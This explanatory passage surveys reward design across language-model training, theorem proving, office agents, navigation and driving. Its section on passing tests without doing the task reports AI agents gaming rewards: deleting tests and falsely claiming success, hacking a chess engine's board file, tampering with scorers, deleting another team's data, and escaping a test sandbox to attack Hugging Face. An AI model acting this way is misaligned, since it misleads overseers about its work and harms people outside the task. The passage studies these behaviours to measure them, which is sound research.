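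Another approach compares new answers with good answers that already exist. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract key points from up to three reference answers, with a few keywords for each point. During training, a program looks for those keywords in the new answer and checks their order. The content score is the length of the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in both answers, divided by the length of the longer keyword list. If the reference contains "sunlight, water, carbon dioxide, glucose" and the new answer contains "water, sunlight, glucose", the longest shared sequence has two keywords, so the score is 2/4. Other small programs score the answer's style, such as its length and formatting. The reward is the average of the content and style scores.

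Jiang and colleagues trained the same pretrained models with several kinds of reward. The table gives average scores on five tests of open-ended instructions.

| Training | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Imitating good answers | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Rubric with a model as judge | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Keywords and style checks | 31.1 | 39.8 |

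All the trained models in the table learned from 10,000 prompts. Every reward produced a large gain over pretraining alone, but imitating good answers produced most of that gain without any reinforcement learning. The rubric added only 1.6 and 0.9 points over imitation, and the keyword method added 4.4 and 3.5. Language models also judged some of the tests, so the scores may reflect some of the judges' biases.

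The keyword reward is easy to obtain because a program computes it during training, but it doesn't always reflect an answer's meaning. For example, "Plants need no sunlight" is false but contains the keyword "sunlight", while an excellent answer that uses different words loses points. Jiang and colleagues say that their method covers tone only indirectly, through the content score. Their reward is computed by rules, but those rules measure how closely an answer resembles a few good ones.

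Rubrics have a better-documented weakness. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which the judge with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4 per cent. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but much less concise and less accurate.

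About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded the model for including something, such as a statement that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. The model could therefore earn points by adding more statements, and little weight was left to penalise padding or mistakes. It could also satisfy safety items with a stock line telling the user to consult a doctor.

The judge can also be at fault. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Judges tend to favour long answers, flattery and answers that claim to be good, and reward hacking begins when training increases the bias part of the score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which some models learned to fool the judge by adding long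 evaluations of their own answers.

A second judge can help detect the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading a model's answers every 20 training steps with both the judge used in training and a stronger model from a different family. If one judge consistently scores higher by the same amount, the gap between their scores stays constant. A growing gap suggests that the model is learning to get high scores from the training judge in particular. The stronger judge can also be wrong, so a constant gap does not prove that the answers are improving.

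The method leaves out a random selection of rubric items at each step, so the model never trains on quite the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. Either approach could make a rubric harder to exploit, but the judge still decides whether an answer meets each item.

### Separating kinds of failure

A single number also gives little information about what went wrong. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* by training a model to write small interactive web applications. A user's request might have many good solutions, and a bad solution can fail in several ways.

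Under their reward, an application earns 0 if its format or source code is invalid, and 0.1 if the code is valid but would fail when it runs. An application that should run earns between 0.2 and 1, depending on how many of the rubric's requirements it meets and how serious its faults are.

Training generates several applications for each request and compares each application's reward with the group's average. With an all-or-nothing reward, the applications in a group often all score 0, so the comparison provides no information. The staged reward still distinguishes an application with one broken button from one that won't start.

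The judge also identifies the parts of the code that probably caused each fault. If an application scores below its group's average, training penalizes those parts up to three times as heavily as the rest of the code. If it scores above average, training reinforces those parts slightly less than the rest.

| Training | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.85% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 27.00% |
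| Staged reward | 33.00% |
| Staged reward, faulty code always penalised | 37.00% |
| Staged reward, faults weighted by the application's relative score | 41.25% |

Every reinforcement learning run started from the model trained by imitation. The all-or-nothing reward barely helped, while the full method raised the pass rate by 14.4 percentage points. Information about where an answer failed therefore contributed more than the staged reward. On a second test with different tasks and grading, the full method raised the score from 71.71 to 76.19.

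Pass rates rose in five of the six kinds of application, including games and data visualisation, but fell from 31.58 to 24.14 per cent for practical tools. Jin and colleagues do not explain the drop. In their training environment, the judge assessed applications largely by reading the source code and working out how they would behave, so a mistaken judgement could reward a feature that did not work.

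## Tasks in language that a program can check

A program can grade some language tasks without a human or AI judge. It can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known answer, run code against a set of tests, or check every line of a formal proof. When a language model's reward is computed by a rule-based check like these, it is called a *verifiable reward*.

A maths problem with a known numerical answer meets all four conditions of a closed world. The model's moves are tokens, each move adds one token to the text, a program can score the final answer, and the model can try again as often as its trainers like. The trainers make this small part of mathematics closed by choosing questions with a single correct answer, but deciding which questions are worth asking is still an open-ended task.

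### Comparing answers to the same question

The Chinese company DeepSeek tested how much a language model could improve with such rewards and no human feedback. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the model, R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning without first imitating worked solutions. Its reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. To score accuracy, a program compared the model's final answer with the correct one or ran its code on test cases. The format score depended on whether the model put its reasoning and its answer between the right markers.

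The training method, *group relative policy optimisation*, has the model answer each question 16 times and compares the answers with one another. Each answer receives an *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Ignoring any reward for format, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer has one of about −0.58.

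| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a large advantage, but the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this a critical challenge on difficult questions, and notes that a later method, DAPO, filters out questions that no attempt solves. Filtering saves computing time, but the model still learns nothing from the hardest questions. In self-play, the opponent's strength automatically matches the learner's, whereas here the trainers have to find questions that the model gets right some of the time.

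The method also limits how far one update can go. Let ρ be the new policy's probability of an answer divided by the old policy's. Training maximises the average of

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A] − β × drift

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once the probability of a good answer has risen by a factor of 1 + ε, raising it more does not increase the objective further in that update. The last term is a small penalty for moving away from a reference model, much like the one in InstructGPT.

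Every token in an answer has the same advantage, so training reinforces any mistaken steps in a correct answer along with the rest. A lucky guess also gets the same reward as a sound argument. These problems matter less over many answers if sound reasoning succeeds more often than guessing.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, about 5.3 million in total. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, well above the average human competitor's. The score reached 86.7 per cent when the researchers had it answer each question repeatedly and took the most common answer. Its answers grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, although neither habit was part of the reward.

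For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek computed R1-Zero's reward with rules instead of a learned reward model, because it had seen language models exploit learned reward models during large-scale training. The rules checked only correctness and format, and R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the later model R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance.

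### A proof checker as referee

Comparing final answers works only if someone already knows the correct one, and it doesn't check the reasoning. A *proof assistant* such as Lean avoids both problems. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a program can check whether each step follows. The program accepts any valid proof, so nobody has to supply a correct answer in advance.

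For example, an agent proving that the sum of two even numbers is even can write the numbers as 2m and 2n. It must then find a whole number k for which 2m + 2n = 2k. If it proposes k = m + n, the remaining goal is 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which follows from ordinary algebra. If it proposes k = m × n, the remaining goal is false for most numbers, so Lean will accept no proof of it.

DeepMind's AlphaProof, modelled on AlphaZero, treats proving a theorem as a one-player game. A position is the list of goals still to prove, a move is a step of Lean code, and the agent wins when no goals remain. A network suggests steps, and a search tries them in Lean.

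Self-play gives a chess program new positions to learn from, but Lean does not supply new statements to prove. AlphaProof's researchers therefore used a language model to translate problems from ordinary language into millions of Lean statements. Even if a bad translation changes a problem's meaning, a valid proof of the altered statement is still useful practice.

AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, including the hardest. Another DeepMind program solved the geometry problem, bringing the combined score to silver-medal standard. The computation took days, while contestants had nine hours. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, because a proof of a mistranslated statement would not have counted.

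Checkable tasks have since extended far beyond school contests. In November 2026, people using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentioned a claimed Lean proof made with Anthropic's model Claude, which he planned to cover the following week. Lean checks every step of such a proof, so people only have to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions match the original hypothesis.

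It is unclear from the proof how much training against a checker contributed, because Claude also learned from a lot of human writing. A checker can also help a model that was never trained with it, by rejecting attempts until one passes.

### Checking the state of a computer

A program can check office work by inspecting the files and settings it leaves behind. *UI-Mate* (Tencent's Hy Frontier Team, 2026) describes an agent trained to operate ordinary software from screenshots. When the agent stops, a program inspects the computer's final state and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. A record of the agent's actions would not be enough, because an agent can click "Save" and still not put the file where the user needs it.

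Each task needs its own checker. At a minimum, the checker must return 0 before the agent starts and 1 after someone has done the task properly. Suppose the task is to export June's invoices as a PDF to the Accounts folder. If the checker only looks for a PDF in that folder and May's is already there, it returns 1 at the start, and training rewards the agent for doing nothing. If it requires a file name that wasn't in the instruction, it may return 0 for good work.

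A checker can satisfy both requirements and still give the wrong result for other states, because testing the start and the finish covers only two of the many states in which an agent might leave the computer. For example, a checker that looks only for a new PDF in the folder will also accept a blank one.

The Tencent team also built a test of 100 long office tasks across 41 applications. UI-Mate fully completed 41.0 per cent of them, compared with 23.3 per cent for the model it started from. Its training combined imitation with reinforcement learning, so the checked rewards account for only part of the gain.

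On 33 of these tasks, showing UI-Mate one demonstration raised the rate of full completion from 17.2 to 35.4 per cent. The demonstrations came from another agent's successful attempts at the same tasks, so they revealed much of the solution. But the UI-Mate team also argues that instructions usually leave out things people take for granted, such as where they keep files and how they name them. Whoever writes a checker has to settle these details in advance, even when the user has not stated them.

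The Tencent team points out that short tasks in a single application take little effort to set up, so they accumulate in training data, while long tasks that move information between programs remain scarce. An agent can therefore train on a lot of office work and get little practice at the harder parts.

### What carries over to conversation

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a first indication of whether training on tasks that a program can check also improves a model's conversation. It reports scores for DeepSeek's R1-Zero and for each stage of R1's training, including two chat tests in which a language model judges the answers against another model's.

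| Model or stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: checked rewards only | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| R1, after imitating a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| R1, after checked rewards | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| R1, after imitating more varied examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1, after checked and learned rewards together | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

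The training stage with program-checked rewards raised R1's maths score by 15 points, while one of its chat scores rose slightly and the other fell slightly. The final stage, which added reward models for helpfulness and safety, raised the two chat scores by 25.5 and 16.7 points. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

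The final stage also changed the mixture of prompts, so these figures cannot separate the effect of the reward from that of the prompts. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the reward and the prompts independently. They trained copies of a pretrained 4-billion-parameter model, using the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each time. The prompts were competition maths problems, web questions from many subjects or open-ended chat requests.

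For maths and web questions, the researchers either rewarded responses that matched a reference answer or used a reward model to score the whole response without one. To check for a match, they used a rule for maths and a small language model for web questions.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 (maths) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
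| Maths | Checked answer | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web | Checked answer | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half maths, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on checked answers also improved chat, raising the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to about 30 or 35, but training with the reward model raised it much further. More data did not help. An earlier model, which other researchers trained with checked answers on 46 times as many web questions, scored 30.3.

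The reward model made little difference on maths problems. Its advantage grew as the prompts became more open-ended, and the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.3 with maths prompts to 61.2 with chat prompts. Yin and colleagues suggest that the choice of reward matters when responses can differ in more than the final answer. A checker gives a clear explanation and a muddled one the same reward if both end in the same number. Responses to competition problems differ in little besides the final answer, so a reward model has few other qualities to reinforce.

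The judge in these chat tests was a language model that could share the reward model's biases. With a different model as judge, the gap on AlpacaEval between chat training and checked maths training shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0, though the ranking stayed the same. The reward model also encouraged longer answers, but chat training still led on Arena-Hard, by 77.0 to 62.8, after adjusting for length and formatting.

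Combining the rewards helped, but the results depended on the order. Training on checked maths first and then on chat with the reward model produced the highest MATH500 score, 83.2, and an Arena-Hard score of 80.3. Its AlpacaEval score was 48.8, below the 61.2 from chat training alone. In the reverse order, maths training lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2. These were short, single-turn answers from small models, so the results may not hold for agents that work for hours.

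### New abilities or greater reliability

Training on chat improved maths scores almost as much as training on maths did, although the reward model for chat was never given a correct answer. Training with the checker did slightly better on the hardest problems, scoring 14.3 per cent on recent AIME exams against 11.7 for chat training. Even 1,000 chat prompts raised the MATH500 score from 71.6 to 76.4. So few prompts are unlikely to teach a model much mathematics, so it had probably learned most of it in pretraining. Yin and colleagues offer another possible reason for the gains, that a strong reward model may recognise correct reasoning.

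Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power can bring it out. But they also skipped imitation in the hope that new ways of reasoning would emerge.

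Researchers often test this with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a pretrained model solves problem A 30 per cent of the time and problem B 2 per cent of the time. Training raises its success rate on A to 90 per cent but reduces its rate on B to zero. The model's average over the two problems rises from 16 to 45 per cent.

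| Attempts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 32 | 74% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model looks much better with one attempt, but it can no longer solve B. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported this pattern in real models. Models trained on verifiable rewards did better than the pretrained models when given few attempts, but worse when given many. The researchers concluded that the training had mostly raised the frequency of solutions the pretrained models could already produce, and had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

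Researchers at Nvidia replied the same year that training for longer, on more varied tasks, let a model solve some problems that the original model failed however many attempts it had. Yin and colleagues also found that, on 90 AIME problems, models trained on maths, web and chat prompts beat the pretrained model at every number of attempts up to 32. But 32 attempts would usually miss a solution that the pretrained model finds once in several hundred attempts.

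The gains in Yin and colleagues' study came mostly from better reasoning. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6 per cent to about 20 per cent. Better formatting could not have produced the eight-point gain, because the pretrained model lost only 1.8 per cent of MATH500 questions by reasoning correctly but using the wrong format.

Each side can draw an argument from the group-relative method. Training can reinforce only solutions that the model already finds occasionally. But each update starts from the improved model, so a solution that the original model would find once in a billion attempts might turn up once in a hundred after some rounds of training, which can then reinforce it. AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman chess through many such improvements, although it also used search to find better moves.

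How much the dispute matters in practice depends on whether anyone can recognise the right attempt. With a proof checker, a model that succeeds once in 256 attempts can still find the proof, though it needs more computation than one that succeeds immediately. Someone who asks for advice and receives 256 different answers has no such checker, so greater reliability matters much more to them.

### Passing the test without doing the task

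Unlike checkmate, a passed test suite is only evidence of success. Suppose a customer wants a function that identifies leap years, and the tests cover 2023, 2024 and 2025. The correct rule earns the same reward as a rule that accepts every multiple of four, which is wrong for 2100, or a program that stores the three expected answers, because all three pass the tests.

An agent may also be able to change the tests. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, describes a coding agent that had to update a set of tests. It deleted one it had failed to convert, then told the user that it had converted the tests. Zhang examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2 per cent.

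Even in chess, an agent can cheat if it has access to the computer that runs the game. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told language models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 never won normally, but it hacked the game's environment in 88 per cent of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. An earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, attempted hacks in 36 per cent of 123 runs. AlphaZero could not do this because it could only choose legal moves.

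Some models now cheat much more often than others. Gray Swan, a safety-testing company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary among the forms of cheating. In one scenario, an agent asked to free storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

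| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so small differences near the top mean little. But chance could not plausibly explain the gap between the top and the bottom. The tracker tests finished models and does not show how each one learned to cheat, but its lowest rates show that a highly capable agent need not cheat often.

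Agents' instructions and teammates also affect whether they cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Some may have taken the instruction to mean that only the tests mattered.

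Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34 per cent still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. The cheating also carried over to new problems with no teammates' work to copy, where 70 per cent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32 per cent if they had seen an empty record.

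Counting cheats is difficult because a successful cheat produces a passing score. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents that solved test problems using information they would not have had in a realistic setting. NIST used software to search records of the agents' work for such cases and had people confirm what it found, but the search could still miss some. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) deliberately plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent takes one. This method covers only the planted shortcuts, and an agent could still invent another.

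In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, broke out of their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. A program could score the agents' work, but the operators had failed to close the environment. The escaped agents could harm people unconnected to the test, and resetting the test machines could not undo that harm.

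## Navigation and driving

It is much easier to judge whether a robot has reached the kitchen than whether a chatbot has comforted someone. Giving the robot practice is harder, because real collisions can't be undone and no simulator reproduces a real house or street exactly. To avoid real collisions, researchers have trained most robots and cars in simulators and then tried to transfer the skills to the real world.

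### Progress and arrival

The usual navigation reward pays for progress towards the goal and adds a bonus for arrival. Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *DD-PPO*, gave their agent this reward at each step:

rₜ = (dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) − 0.01

Here d is the remaining distance in metres along the shortest walkable route, and the 0.01 is a small charge for taking time. At the end the agent also received 2.5 × SPL, where SPL stands for "success weighted by path length":

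SPL = S × l / max(l, p)

S is 1 if the agent stops within 0.2 metres of the target and 0 otherwise, l is the length of the shortest route, and p is the length of the route the agent took. For a target 10 metres away, ignoring discounting, the totals might look like this:

| What the agent does | Progress | Charge for time | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortest route in 50 actions | 10 | −0.50 | 2.50 | 12.00 |
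| Takes a 20-metre route in 100 actions | 10 | −1.00 | 1.25 | 10.25 |
| Stops a metre short after 46 actions | 9 | −0.46 | 0 | 8.54 |
| Circles back to the start in 50 actions | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |

The progress rewards always add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so detours don't increase the total. If the agent were rewarded for steps towards the goal but not penalized for steps away from it, it could collect rewards forever by going in circles. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a common loophole.

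Wijmans and colleagues trained the agent in 3D scans of real buildings. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It had a depth camera and a simulated sensor that gave its position and direction relative to the start, but no map. The simulator had the floor plan, which it needed to compute the reward.

The agent trained for 2.5 billion steps, or about 80 years at one step a second. This took less than three days on 64 graphics processors. In buildings it had not trained in, the best version failed about once in a thousand attempts, and its routes were nearly as short as possible. On a separate test set, different versions succeeded between 97.0 and 99.6 per cent of the time.

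Earlier studies stopped training too soon to show that learned navigators could outperform conventional programs that build a map and plan a route. The learned navigators did worse after 5 million steps of practice, but after 75 million they did better and were still improving.

An agent with an ordinary camera but no position sensor scored an SPL of 0.15 after the same 2.5 billion steps, compared with 0.93 for one that had both. Satellite positioning works poorly indoors, so a real robot has to find its position some other way.

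### From scanned homes to real ones

Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, tested how well such skills survive outside the simulator. They took a wheeled robot to six homes it had never seen and asked it to find a chair, couch, bed, toilet, television or potted plant. They compared three kinds of system over 60 attempts each:

- An *end-to-end* system uses one network to turn camera images directly into movements.
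- A *modular* system builds a map from above that marks obstacles and recognised objects. A learned policy picks a promising place on the map to search, and an ordinary route planner steers the robot there.
- A *classical* system builds the same map but always heads for the nearest unexplored area.

The modular system found the object in 90 per cent of attempts, the classical one in 80 per cent and the end-to-end one in 23 per cent. In one attempt to find a couch, the modular system took 84 steps, while the classical one took 181 because it went through the kitchen. The end-to-end system bumped into things so often that the researchers counted the attempt as a failure.

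Gervet and colleagues summarise the end-to-end result as a fall from 77 per cent in simulation to 23 per cent in reality, but the two figures come from different policies. Before the main test, the researchers scanned one of the homes and compared several policies in the simulated copy and in the real home.

| System | Simulated benchmark | Scanned copy of the home | Real home |
|---|---|---|---|
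| End-to-end, benchmark's camera settings | 77% | 80% | 0% |
| End-to-end, robot's camera settings | 71% | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with object recognition learned from real photographs | 61% | 60% | 10% |
| The same, without reinforcement learning | 48% | 50% | 30% |
| Modular | 81% | 80% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% | 90% |

The policy that scored 77 per cent in simulation failed every attempt in the real home, while one that scored only 48 per cent in simulation went on to score 23 per cent across the six homes. Among the end-to-end policies, every change that lowered the simulation score either raised the real-world score or left it unchanged.

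All four end-to-end policies first learned by imitating 80,000 human demonstrations, and three then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for finding the object. Gervet and colleagues conclude that this second stage can overfit a policy to the simulator. Their evidence is thin, since each policy made only ten attempts in the real home and the difference is one success versus three.

The result also doesn't count against reinforcement learning in general, because the modular system's search policy learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with a reward for reducing the distance to the nearest target object. The policy transferred well because its input was a map. A bed looks the same on the map whether the bed is simulated or real, but simulated images differ from real ones in many small ways. An object recogniser trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on a standard accuracy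 measure in simulation and 0.10 on real images.

Simulation was also a poor guide to how the modular system would fail in real homes. Five of its six failures there came from the depth sensor. For example, noise in the readings closed off a doorway on the map, and a mirror added a second bed. The simulator assumed perfect depth readings, so it could not produce these failures. Misidentified objects, often the result of poor scans, caused more than half of the system's failures in simulation but none in the real homes.

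### Practice on real robots

Training on the robot itself avoids the gap between simulation and reality. Gervet and colleagues call such training expensive, slow and potentially unsafe, and note that mobile robots need constant supervision. It is better suited to tasks such as grasping, because a robot arm at a table does little damage when it makes mistakes.

In November 2025, the American company Physical Intelligence reported training π\*0.6, a model that controls robot arms, to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes on real equipment. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes took over to correct a mistake. The reward was −1 for every time step, with a large extra penalty if the attempt failed, so a quick success scored best.

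A second network learned from these scores to predict how far the robot was from finishing, and the policy then learned to favour actions that reduced that distance. The company reported that this more than doubled successful attempts per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. The reward still depended on human judgement, but people agree much more easily on whether a box is assembled than on which of two replies is kinder.

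### Rewards that favour a crash

A driving reward has to measure more than whether the car arrives. Knox and colleagues say it should include collisions, travel time, traffic law, fuel, vehicle wear, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone nearby. These aims conflict, and someone has to decide how much weight to give each. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that good driving depends on the region, the weather and the type of road.

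It is easy to get the weights badly wrong. CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, came with an example of reinforcement learning that used this reward:

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

The terms measure changes in distance travelled towards the goal in metres (d), speed in kilometres per hour (v), collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1 (c), and the share of the car on the pavement (s) or in the opposite lane (o). Knox and colleagues calculated the total for three versions of a one-kilometre trip, again without discounting:

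| Trip | Distance | Speed | Damage and lane penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crashes halfway at 60 km/h | 500 | 3 | −2 | 501 |
| Arrives safely | 1,000 | 3 | 0 | 1,003 |

The reward is still highest for arriving safely, so it does not encourage crashing. But completely destroying the car subtracts only 0.00002 points, which the agent regains by driving 0.02 millimetres, so a car that crashes halfway through every trip scores far higher than one that never leaves its parking space.

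Knox and colleagues could compare crashing with staying parked under nine published driving rewards, and seven gave the crash a higher total. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where crashes cause no injuries. For the other two rewards, they calculated how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked. Under the stricter of the two, this rate was about one crash per kilometre, which they roughly estimated to be 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States.

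*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers. By the same method, if each safe kilometre earns about 1,003 points, a crash penalty of about 830 million points would make driving at that crash rate break even with staying parked.

An untrained agent crashes constantly, so with a penalty that large it may learn that the best policy is never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full value as the agent improves.

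Designers often try to make learning easier by rewarding habits that usually go with good driving. In 13 of the 19 papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed, designers did this, for example by rewarding cars for staying in the middle of the lane or penalising them for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. The eight research teams that explained how they chose their rewards all adjusted them by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. A reward chosen this way may work only in the conditions where the team tested it.

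Knox and colleagues propose expressing every term of the reward function in money, which would put injuries, delays and repairs on one scale, but people would still have to agree on the prices. Passengers, pedestrians and taxi companies may value a saved minute or a small risk differently, so scoring driving involves some of the same disagreement that makes conversation hard to score.

### Self-play on simulated streets

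*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* applied the training method of the board-game programs to traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple built a simulator called Gigaflow in which copies of one network control every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. It ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, on distorted versions of eight maps. The agents drove 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in less than ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. At the researchers' estimate of under $5 per million kilometres, this cost less than $8,000.

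The reward has nine terms. Agents earn points for reaching goals, staying aligned with the lane, and keeping up their speed. They lose points for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing, crossing a stop line on red, and taking time. A program computes all of these exactly from the simulator's state.

Instead of choosing one set of weights, the researchers gave each agent random weights and included them in its input, so a single network learned many styles of driving. Some agents were cautious, others tended to run red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. Trainers can later choose a style by setting the weights, without retraining.

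Random weights also gave the agents a wider range of opponents than copies with identical aims would have. Agents could not see each other's weights or destinations, so they had to cope with behaviour they could not predict. The researchers also had up to 5 per cent of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10 per cent brake suddenly for no reason.

Discounting reduces the value of later rewards, so if a light stays red for long enough, the benefit of arriving sooner can outweigh the penalty for running it. The researchers limited red lights to ten seconds in training and removed the time penalty while a car was stopped. The trained agents also waited at the much longer red lights that sometimes appeared in tests.

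Agents needed about 90 million kilometres of driving to merge reliably when an obstruction forced several lanes into one. With little training, they crashed or got stuck.

### How far the simulated drivers can go

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three outside benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training it on any of them. It beat the best earlier systems on all three, including those built for a single benchmark. The maps in nuPlan and Waymax came from real cities, so the policy's driving generalized beyond the eight maps it trained on.

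The benchmarks define good driving differently. CARLA penalizes running a red light almost as heavily as hitting a car, while nuPlan has no penalty for running red lights and strongly rewards progress. Doing well on all three benchmarks is therefore better evidence of skill than a high score on one.

In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers reviewed each collision and judged that five were avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others happened because another car swerved into the policy's car or the scenario began with two road users already overlapping. The scenarios start from recordings of real traffic, but a formula controls the other cars, so the test does not show how people would react to the policy.

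In Gigaflow itself, agents averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. For this test the researchers reduced the random disturbances and set every agent's weights to favour safety, so each agent shared the road only with careful copies of itself. The Waymax scenarios last eight seconds each and add up to about 98 hours, so five avoidable collisions amount to about one every 20 hours. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the Waymax scenarios include many difficult moments and some faulty behaviour by other cars. But the size of the gap suggests that the 17.5-year figure depends heavily on how the other cars drive.

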